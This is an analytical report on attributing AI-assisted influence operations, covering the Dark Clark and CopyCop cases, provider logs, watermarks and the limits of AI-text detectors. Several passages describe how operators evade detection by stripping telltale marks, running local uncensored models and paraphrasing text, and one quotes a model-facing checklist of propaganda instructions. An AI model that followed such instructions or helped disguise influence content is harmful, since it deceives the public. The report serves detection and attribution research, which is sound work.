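# Attributing AI-generated influence operations: evidence, probability and confidence

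## What an attribution claims

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. An attribution is a claim about where such an operation came from, ranging from "somebody made this with AI" to "this government ordered it". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, contains a typical one. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators ran a sham research institute in Latin America and spread stories that damaged Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators appeared to work from Russia. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented person who fronted the institute.

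A headline writer could shorten this to "Russian AI campaign", which combines at least five claims: that AI generated the content, that one group controlled the accounts, that the operators were in Russia, that an organisation employed them, and that the Russian government directed the organisation. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence in Dark Clark supports only the earlier ones.

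### Five claims in one headline

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) makes a weaker claim about AI than its headline suggests. It reports that the Dark Clark accounts mainly wrote internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. Much of what the institute published looked like original research by staff it had hired in Latin America. The operators did use ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. The label "AI campaign" therefore describes the forgeries and internal reports better than the institute's articles.

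An earlier case shows how easily readers lose this distinction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, but not the articles on the institute's website or the reports built on its "sovereignty index", which flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* stated directly under its headline that the operation used ChatGPT to build an institute "complete with papers, an index". Fortune (2026) reported that the institute rejected the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank.

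OpenAI can rule out only its own models, so when it finds that they did not make something, another developer's model still could have. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) found that the operators of a Russian influence operation used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

Coordination is the separate claim that the same people control accounts presented as unrelated. In the Burke case, one ChatGPT user generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland, the United States and Türkiye, then repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. That is good evidence that the same people ran the channels. The logos would be equally good evidence of this wherever those people were based, and whether AI or a human designer made them. We can also infer little from coordination about what lower-level participants knew or intended.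 The Latin American researchers in Dark Clark did real work in good faith and, as far as OpenAI could tell, had no idea that a Russian group employed them.

To identify the operators' country, investigators have to rely heavily on language, working habits and mistakes. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs, services that make a user appear to be somewhere else. One article on the Burke website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and a German or English speaker would be very unlikely to use the word for the traffic-light coalition. The phrase suggests a Slavic-speaking author, but not Russia in particular. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but that judgment covers only the ChatGPT users. A handful of real people in Israel may also have represented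 the institute, and OpenAI could not determine what connection they had to the operators.

An attribution may also identify who hired the operator. OpenAI thought Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company. Alongside Dark Clark, it exposed an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in real outlets. OpenAI thought this also looked like a commercial actor running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the actor. A firm in Tehran or Moscow can have private and foreign clients, so tracing an operation to a company there does not show that the government ordered it.

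One candidate employer for the operators behind Dark Clark is Politology, also known as La Compania, a Russian organisation that grew out of the influence network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They also took credit for things that others had already linked to Politology, including a made-up story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI found that they also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, which weakens the second piece of evidence. OpenAI did not conclude that the same organisation ran both Dark Clark and the activities linked to Politology.

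The last claim, government direction, has the opposite problem. In February 2026 the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories and its partners published leaked documents according to which the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken over Politology. If genuine, the documents are strong evidence about Politology, but they bear on Dark Clark only if Politology ran it, which OpenAI could not establish. A later investigation found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but did not connect those subscriptions with the banned accounts. The Russian service of Radio Free Europe nevertheless published Dubrovsky's *The Kremlin's "Dark Clark"* under a standfirst that attributed the whole operation to "Russian special services". That may be right, but OpenAI had not claimed it.

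### Four grades of precision

Analysts can describe how far down this list they got using the four grades of precision in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and a Ukrainian government centre. The right-hand column applies these grades to Dark Clark.

| What the attribution identifies | What it leaves open | Dark Clark |
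|---|---|---|
| A territory: actors working from country X | Who they are and whom they work for | Reached: the operators appeared to be in Russia |
| Individuals associated with organisation Y | Whether the operation was government policy | Not reached: possible links to Politology |
| Organisation Y, tied to or acting for country X | Which people did the work | Leaked documents tie Politology to the SVR, but nothing firm ties Dark Clark to Politology |
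| Named people working for organisation Y on behalf of country X | Little | Not reached: nobody has publicly named the people behind "Mia Clark" |

Public attributions seldom reach the bottom row. Smith and colleagues' example of a government disclosing that much comes from outside influence operations. In 2018, six months after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England, the British government named two officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, as responsible.

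Each grade usually includes the one below it, but not when the sponsor and operators are in different countries. If a government pays a firm abroad, an analyst who has the contract could name the sponsoring state without knowing where the operators worked. The word "directed" also obscures different degrees of state involvement. Smith and colleagues borrow Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks, which has separate steps for a state that ignores, encourages, shapes, coordinates or orders an operation. A government whose officials only encourage an operation has not directed it, although the public tends to hear both described as "Russia-backed".

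### Probability, confidence and calibration

Whatever the grade, the analyst is rarely certain, and there are two different things to be uncertain about.

A *probability* is how likely a claim is to be true. It applies only to that claim, so an analyst who finds it 95% probable that Dark Clark's operators were in Russia has not given a probability for who paid them. Adding detail to a claim cannot raise its probability, so "Politology ran this from Russia" cannot be more probable than "somebody ran this from Russia".

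Analysts use a *confidence level*, usually low, moderate or high, to rate how good the basis for a judgment is. Suppose two customers both put the chance that a parcel will arrive the next day at 80%. One has recorded 200 deliveries from the same shop, 160 of which came the next day. The other has ordered only five times, and four of those parcels came the next day. One late parcel would lower the first customer's figure to just under 80% (160 out of 201) and the second customer's to 67% (4 out of 6). Low confidence means that the next piece of evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction.

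Even careful people in the field often confuse confidence with probability. Smith and colleagues line up five rating scales against a single score from 0 to 100, which puts "high confidence" in the same band, 60 to 79, as "likely". The lowest band, 0 to 19, holds both "cannot be judged" and "almost certainly not true". A common score lets organisations that use different scales exchange data, but a reader who sees a 15 cannot tell whether the claim could not be assessed or is almost certainly false. The study's name for this scheme, "confidence intervals", adds to the confusion, because in statistics a confidence interval is a range around an estimate, such as a poll's margin of error. Governments have official scales that tie words such as "likely" to numbers, and they try to keep confidence separate from them.

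*Calibration* is a property of a track record. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. No single day can prove her right or wrong. She can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance every day would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not help anyone tell which days will be wet. Checking an attributor's calibration requires many past claims with stated probabilities and a way to learn later whether each was true. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but analysts of covert operations may wait years or never find out.

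### Who attributes, and what each can see

Smith and colleagues sort the evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual kinds, and note that each can come from open, proprietary or classified sources. Hardly any organisation has access to all three types of source, and an attributor's access limits which of the five claims it can make.

AI companies hold provider records, their own logs of prompts, outputs and account details. These records are among the best evidence that AI generated a given post. They can also reveal things that no outsider would find, such as Dark Clark's reports to its superior, which OpenAI could read because the operators had ChatGPT write them. But a company sees only what the operators do with its own product, and many of their requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone"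 of tasks, like translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

Social media platforms can see where accounts connect from and who else uses the same device or phone number. Some of this information has become public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that one of the Iranian operation's invented journalists, an "American freelance writer" called Ervin B. Hoskins, had an X account connected through a "West Asia android app" and an Instagram account that Instagram placed in Iran. Smith and colleagues object that platforms attributing operations judge only what happens on their own service and often announce a conclusion without the technical data behind it, so outsiders cannot rate the method.

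Research groups, universities and journalists work mainly from open sources: domain registrations, archived pages, posting times, and sometimes a leak. Careful work with these sources can reveal a lot. After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked for replacement websites. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if at least two technical traces matched, such as a server address and a Google Analytics code. But platforms restricted researchers' access to their data in 2024 and 2025, so researchers have less evidence to work from. Commercial firms fall somewhere in between. Microsoft has its own threat analysts, and other companies sell intelligence or databases that link internet addresses, phone numbers and emails to named businesses and people.

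Governments are the most likely to learn who gave the order, because they can intercept communications, run human sources and obtain company data by warrant. They also have the strongest reasons to withhold what they know, since publishing the evidence may expose the source.

In the United States, several of the government units that did this work in public were shut down in 2025. ASIS International reported that spring that the Justice Department had closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and that the State Department had closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the 2024 successor to the Global Engagement Center. The campaign group Issue One also recorded mass layoffs at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, followed in August. According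 to The Cipher Brief, the Center had worked with the FBI and CISA on regular public updates about foreign propaganda during the 2024 election.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* described the changes to the Center as "refocusing functions". The Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote that the Director of National Intelligence had reduced the Center's functions, moved them into other parts of the intelligence community, and so dismantled the last federal body dedicated to the subject. Both descriptions are compatible with the law that authorised the Center, which, as Just Security explained, doesn't allow anyone to formally close it until 2028. After August 2025 the Center therefore still existed in law, but in a much reduced form. The agencies can still collect intelligence, but the country lost most of the staff who turned it into something the public could read. Companies such as OpenAI now supply many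 of the attributions that Americans see.

Britain, by contrast, plans to set up a National Centre for Information Defence "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it in September 2026 but gave few details, according to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026). Intelligence agencies and social media companies are helping to work out how the centre could operate. If both contribute data, it would have classified and platform evidence on the same case, which public attributors almost never have.

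## Direct evidence of AI generation: provider records, leaked prompts and watermarks

Analysts can sometimes establish that AI produced a text or image without judging its style. The company that runs the model may have the output in its logs, the operators may have accidentally published part of the model's reply, or the file may carry a mark added by the AI tool. Any of these can establish that AI was used for a particular post. The absence of all three is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because operators can use a model that sends no logs to anyone and adds no marks.

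### Provider records

OpenAI's investigators can take the logged outputs of a suspicious ChatGPT account and search the internet for the same text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes such a search for an account linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user had asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Four Telegram accounts had also posted comments from a single batch. None of the X or Telegram accounts declared a connection to Rybar.

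A match on one short comment would be weak evidence, since two people can easily write "Shame on them!" under the same news story. Six matches from one batch would be much stronger. Even if each tweet had a one-in-a-hundred chance of appearing on X by coincidence, which is a high estimate for a full sentence, six independent coincidences would happen about once in a trillion times. The text could instead have been copied from X into ChatGPT, because people do paste existing posts into a chatbot to translate them, but then it would be in the prompt and the posts would be older than the log entry. A good match is therefore close to proof that an individual post came from ChatGPT.

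Investigators can also use the logs to tell whether ChatGPT wrote a text or only edited it. In a campaign about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT edit an article on 26 October 2025, and the article appeared online the next day. This proves that ChatGPT edited the article, but a person may have written the draft. The same distinction applies to pictures. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to generate cartoons and comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills. They also used it to add text to generic images of the electricity market. Both kinds of picture appeared on X, but most people would call only the cartoons AI-generated.

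Some operators alter the output before publishing it. OpenAI found an article in the Rudnev campaign that was nearly identical to ChatGPT's version but without the em-dashes. A separate operation, probably from Russia, placed articles on African news sites. Someone had removed the em-dashes from an article on a Ghanaian site, leaving a garbled sentence. That operator had also asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes and to write like a human journalist. An investigator with the logs can still find such articles by searching for nearly identical text, but a reader who relies on em-dashes to spot AI text would miss them.

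A match doesn't show how the text got from ChatGPT to the account that posted it. OpenAI could not work this out for the Rybar tweets, and the accounts that posted them also posted material that its models had not written. The account holders might have belonged to the network, taken payment from it or picked up ready-made comments from somewhere else.

As with Stop News, the records miss whatever the operators do with other companies' models. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several platforms, but the posts did not appear to come from its models. The user's reports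 referred to locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. On the art-sharing site Pixiv, one account had used the hashtag on five cartoons. The site listed four of them as AI-generated, so AI apparently made those four, but OpenAI had no record of it.

The Chinese campaign against data centres had a sister operation with a similar gap in the evidence. Some of its X accounts posted text generated by ChatGPT. Others reposted and amplified those accounts and falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. None of this second group appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had good reasons to think the accounts belonged together, but could establish AI authorship for only some of them.

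Smith and colleagues complain that platforms withhold their technical data. The complaint also applies to OpenAI, which publishes screenshots of the posts it has matched but seldom the log entries. When operators run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company has logs to search.

### Leaks from the CopyCop websites

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites whose operators appear to run models this way. Most of the direct evidence that they use AI comes from their own mistakes.

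The network spreads stories for Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation. VIGINUM, France's agency for foreign digital interference, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. VIGINUM treats CopyCop as a separate network of at least 293 sites, run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia. It says Storm-1516 uses CopyCop almost systematically. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, uses both names for the same thing.

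The sites need a steady supply of ordinary news to look like real local newspapers, so the operators have a language model rewrite other outlets' articles. If nobody reads the result before it goes online, any remark the model adds goes online too. Recorded Future had already found 12 such sites in 2024, and Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that the rewriting was done with "cynical tone and biased context".

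Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) quotes a passage from February 2025 on a site posing as an American news outlet. The passage states that the model cannot visit websites and will rely on information up to January 2023. This is about as good as a log entry for showing that a language model handled the article. It is much weaker evidence of which model was used, and Insikt Group needed several further steps to identify the model.

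Dougan had told a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that he wanted to train Western models on Russian material, and had mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. A French television interview with him showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Insikt Group also found a login page for similar software on a server with ties to him. This evidence is consistent with Dougan running Llama himself, as the Washington Post had earlier reported. But Insikt Group also named two particular models, Dolphin and Lexi. It had looked for a Llama model with a knowledge cutoff near January 2023, settled on one with a cutoff of March 2023, and picked the two most popular uncensored versions.

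Models often give the wrong date for their own cutoff, as Insikt Group acknowledges, and a model's popularity is weak evidence that a particular operator downloaded it. Insikt Group also words its confidence inconsistently, describing both versions as "likely" in use in its key findings but one of them as "potentially" in use in its detailed discussion. It rates the claim that CopyCop runs its own uncensored models as very likely, and that claim has much better support.

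VIGINUM had been more cautious in May 2025. It wrote that the sites mainly carried press articles reworded with generative AI tools, and it named no model.

### The French articles

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, searched systematically for such slips in 2,646 French articles, dated between December 2024 and December 2025, from 84 sites that VIGINUM and Insikt Group had linked to the campaign. The sites were going offline during collection, so the sample is limited to what the researchers could still reach and is not random. For comparison they used 2,385 human-written articles on similar topics from SIPA Ouest-France, a French newspaper group. Four of the researchers work for the group, and the campaign impersonated its main newspaper.

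They gave each article to a language model, Qwen3.6, and asked it to look for traces of AI generation. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, and gave each a single label:

- 115 contained remarks about the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron.
- 81 contained a claimed identity, typically an "expert with over 30 years of experience" in some field.
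- 42 contained stray English, from whole summaries to hybrids such as "Toutef however".

At least one flagged article appeared on 50 of the 84 sites.

The remarks about the task are the best evidence, because a human writer has no reason to produce them. The claimed identities come mainly from one website, so they are little evidence about the other 83, and a human fraudster could invent thirty years of experience. Some of the English fragments are even weaker evidence. One of the study's examples, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is the standard wording of a subscription box on many WordPress sites. CopyCop uses WordPress, so the phrase may have come from the page template. The English fragments were scattered across many outlets, and Icard and colleagues do not break the 50 sites down by type of leak, so some sites may be in the count only because of a fragment like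 this.

Icard and colleagues call their figures approximate because nobody checked the flags against human judgments. If Qwen wrongly flagged 5% of clean articles, about half of the 238 would be false alarms. Running Qwen on the Ouest-France articles would have given an estimate of that rate, but Icard and colleagues report no such run. Qwen may also have missed leaks, so the count could instead be too low.

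One leak is hard to explain away. An article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opens with a ten-point "Instructions Checklist" in English, in which the model reports on its own compliance. Judging by the list, the operators wanted it to:

1. extract the article;
2. rewrite it in French;
3. make it different while keeping the essence and the characters;
4. leave out any mention of other media;
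5. condemn Macron;
6. condemn Ukraine's President Zelensky;
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership;
8. focus on France's economic problems, if the original mentions them;
9. speak positively of Putin;
10. avoid writing about people the original does not mention.

The list shows the political purpose of the rewriting as well as AI authorship. It is better evidence of what the operators asked for than of what the model did. Under point 5, for example, the model wrote that it had added a direct condemnation of the French president, and quoted the words "we firmly oppose". But in the article, those words introduce a rejection of conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The instructions also conflict, because the model cannot satisfy both point 9 and point 10 if the original does not mention Putin.

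The full list of instructions appears in one article, but Icard and colleagues argue that the operators applied it across the whole collection. They compared the collection with the Ouest-France articles and found the expected effects. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average campaign article, against 32% of the average Ouest-France article, which fits the instruction to leave out other media. The campaign articles also scored lower on a measure of objectivity (0.55 against 0.74) and were more negative. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, against 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

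But the two collections differ in more than authorship, since one is propaganda from 84 fake sites and the other is journalism from 12 mainstream sources. A human propagandist would probably also quote fewer people and complain more than a mainstream journalist. Earlier research found adequate sources in 35% of a different set of propaganda articles, which VIGINUM had identified in 2023, and in 80% of mainstream articles. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of propaganda, though they think the match with the written instructions helps, and it does a little. The repeated sentences are also ambiguous, because people who run fake news sites can copy and paste.

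Icard and colleagues conclude that the evidence across the 84 sites leaves little room for any explanation other than an automated pipeline. Their conclusion is convincing for the network as a whole, since VIGINUM and Insikt Group had separately reached the same view and the task remarks are hard to explain otherwise. It is less secure for any single article among the 91% that were not flagged, or for the 34 sites where Qwen found nothing. An operator who cleans up the text before publishing would leave no leak.

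### Testing which model wrote them

Icard and colleagues also tried to check Insikt Group's claim about Llama. They used RAIDAR, a method based on the observation that language models tend to change AI-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it.

The researchers gave every article in both collections to seven models, each with seven different prompts such as "Polish this text in French". They then counted the fewest characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the rewrite, and calculated:

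score = 1 − (number of character changes ÷ length of the longer text)

If a model rewrites a 1,500-character article with 300 changes and doesn't make it longer, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing. If a Llama 3 model wrote the campaign's articles, Llama 3 models should change them less than they change Ouest-France's articles.

Three of the seven models belonged to the Llama 3 family. Dolphin and Lexi were Insikt Group's two candidates. Icard and colleagues added Meta's standard Llama 3.1 as a third, although Insikt Group had named only uncensored versions. The other four models served as comparisons.

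| Model | Family | Suspected beforehand | Articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 | Yes | The campaign's |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | The campaign's |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | The campaign's |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral | No | The campaign's, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr | Mistral | No | The campaign's |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
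| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma | No | Ouest-France's |

All three Llama models behaved as Insikt Group's claim implied. So did both Mistral models, which nobody had suspected, and Mistral itself showed the strongest effect. On this test alone, Mistral would be the leading candidate.

The operators may have used a Mistral model for some of the articles, since they had a year in which to switch. Llama and Mistral models may also respond similarly to text from either family, and Icard and colleagues suggest that the two families share a signal. In that case the test can't tell them apart. The type of source also matters, because a model may change less in a short, quote-free article than in a newspaper report, whoever wrote it. That would not easily explain why Gemma did the opposite, so the models are probably responding to something beyond the type of article. However, the average effect was small.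 The difference between the two collections accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores, far too little to classify a single article.

The researchers could have checked whether the test can tell the two families apart by having a Llama model and a Mistral model rewrite the same French news stories, then running the test on the results. Computing time may have been an obstacle, as each model took an average of 95.5 hours on a specialised processor. The method also ranks only the models that researchers include, so it could not have identified the real author if that was an eighth model.

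The test is therefore compatible with Insikt Group's attribution but adds little evidence for it. The case for Llama still rests mainly on what Dougan said and the software he used.

### Watermarks and signed provenance data

AI companies can also mark what their tools produce, so that people without access to the logs can check a file. Two systems are in wide use. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for storing signed metadata in a file alongside the picture or sound. The metadata can record who issued the file and whether AI was involved, and the cryptographic signature lets software detect tampering. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in the content itself.

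According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added the SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside the C2PA data, and opened a public checking tool. It extended the watermark to audio in July. In October it announced that it would watermark text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

A positive result is strong evidence, but only that the provider's products handled the file. OpenAI describes its tool as checking for signals that its products "processed" a file. The data centre campaign used captioned pictures, and a generic image with a caption added by ChatGPT could test positive even if a person had taken the original photograph. In principle, somebody could run a genuine, embarrassing photograph through ChatGPT for a trivial edit and then present the mark as proof of forgery. A positive result also does not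 show who is behind an influence operation. The provider might be able to find the account in its logs, but a fact-checker with only the file cannot.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. OpenAI warns developers that its tool may find nothing in an image made by its own models if someone has stripped or tampered with the metadata, if the watermark has degraded, or if the image came from an older model or predates the marks. The tool does not detect images from other companies' models.

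Suppose a fact-checker has 100 suspicious images, 50 real and 50 made with AI, and 15 of the AI images still carry a mark that a detection tool can read. The tool flags only those 15. Of the 85 images left, 35 are AI-generated, so an image with a negative result still has a 41% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50% before the test. If the operators use only models that add no marks, a negative result does not change the probability.

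Reposting is one of the main ways images lose their metadata and watermarks. Editing, converting or sharing a file can remove C2PA metadata, and a screenshot is a new file that never had any. Watermarks tend to survive screenshots better because they are part of the picture, although OpenAI notes that metadata can carry more information when it does survive. A fact-checker therefore does best to find the earliest copy of an image, because later copies may have lost one or both.

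Google began giving journalists and researchers access to a SynthID checker in 2025, and fact-checkers have used positive results to show that an image came from Google's AI tools. They gained a second checker, from OpenAI, in 2026. Both work best on the case fact-checkers see most often, a single viral picture made with a popular app by someone who didn't try to hide its origin, but a careful influence operation can choose a tool that adds no marks.

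Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern, and copying and pasting it strips out any file metadata. The usual approach is to make the model favour certain words, chosen with a secret key, wherever several words would work equally well. Someone with the key can check whether those words appear more often than expected by chance. A tweet offers few such choices, so its watermark is faint, and rewriting the text with another model can remove the watermark.

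Watermarking also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which is why Icard and colleagues consider it unsuitable for campaigns like CopyCop. Operators who run their own copy of Llama have no reason to add a watermark. If they also delete the model's stray remarks before publishing, analysts must rely mostly on statistical detectors, which estimate from an article's wording whether AI wrote it.

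## Statistical detectors and what a positive result is worth

A statistical detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of AI texts it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detector could catch every AI text by flagging everything. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of human texts, and then report the detection rate.

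### How text detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on millions of texts by people and millions by AI models to tell the two apart. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector sold by the company of the same name. Its training data include 16 million news documents and 8 million web articles. It sorts texts into human, AI and mixed. With only the first two classes, a score of 50% could mean either that AI probably wrote half of the text or that there is an even chance that AI wrote all of it. The mixed class removes this ambiguity.

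A classifier picks up any difference between the human and AI text it is trained on, including accidental ones. Adam and colleagues show samples from a dataset of scientific papers in which the human text is all lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal capitals. A network trained on such data could get an excellent score on it by checking for capital letters and then fail on other text.

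Other detectors need no training examples. A language model gives each word in a text a probability, based on the words before it, and AI-generated text tends to consist of words that models rate as probable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. If a three-word text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, predicting each word was as hard as choosing among four equally likely words. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

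Perplexity alone is a poor guide, because the detector has no access to the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for an article about two feuding beekeepers, the article will contain words that any model would score as improbable without that request. The Binoculars detector corrects for this with a second, similar model. It divides the text's perplexity by its "cross-perplexity", which measures how unpredictable one model's guesses about the next word are to the other. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for AI text.

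DetectGPT replaces some of the words in a text and measures how the text's probability changes. Nearly any change to a model's own wording lowers the probability, because that wording is already close to the most probable way to put something. Human wording usually isn't, so changing it can also raise the probability. Fast-DetectGPT applies the same idea with less computation. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles the text instead and compares its perplexity before and after. The rewriting test that Icard and colleagues ran on the Storm-1516 articles is similar to these methods.

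Analysts can now also ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated. This used to work badly. *Humanized but Still True* (2026) cites an early test in which ChatGPT missed most AI text. It works much better with the models of late 2026.

### Long English texts

The best detectors almost never flag long, human-written English texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial classifier, on 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt and the text, caught 97% of the fully AI-generated documents, the same share as Pangram. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one.

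One of the study's authors works for Pangram, and the models may have seen some of the public test documents in training. Desai and colleagues therefore added news articles published after every model in the test was released. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 that Pangram labelled human, about fifty times its rate on the older texts. Some of the flagged articles may be AI-generated ones that Pangram missed.

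Tests by other groups also found that commercial detectors rarely flag human text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 journal abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, although 200 is too few to rule out a true rate of 1.5%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Almost no AI text was online then, so practically every flag was a mistake.

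Visokay and colleagues also ran a free, downloadable detector from the same company on the pages, and it did far worse:

| Test | Human texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | Pangram 4.1 | 0 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 journal abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 0.01% |
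| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages | Open Pangram | 4.5% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in English and another language | Open Pangram | 28.5% |

They had set the open detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on a standard test set. On real English pages the rate was more than 4%, and on bilingual pages it was 28%. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. An influence operation's websites may well look more like these pages than like the test set. A report that says only that "Pangram" flagged an article therefore omits an important detail, which is the specific Pangram detector used.

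Commercial detectors also return "mixed" or "AI-assisted" verdicts, which are less reliable than "AI" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when only "AI" labels counted as positive, but about ten times as high when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted.

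### New models and rewritten text

A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss most AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite 4,000 old journal abstracts, and trained detectors with a false positive rate of 1%. Detectors tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. In practice a new model usually arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it, so they also tried detectors trained only on the vendor's earlier versions. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable Meta model.

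Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. This matters for networks like CopyCop, whose operators run downloaded models, probably including Meta's. If they switch to a new model, detectors may fail for a while without any outward sign.

A cautious analyst might run many detectors and flag any text that at least one of them flags. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this with 23 detectors, one per model version, each with a 1% false positive rate. The combined detectors caught nearly all the AI-generated abstracts but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human ones. If their errors had been independent, they would have wrongly flagged about 21%, so the detectors tended to make mistakes on the same abstracts.

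CopyCop's method makes detection harder, because its model rewrites other outlets' articles instead of writing from scratch. *Humanized but Still True* quotes a comparison from a benchmark called *ARB* (2026). At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of text that a model had generated directly, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Either detector would probably return a negative result on a rewritten Ouest-France story.

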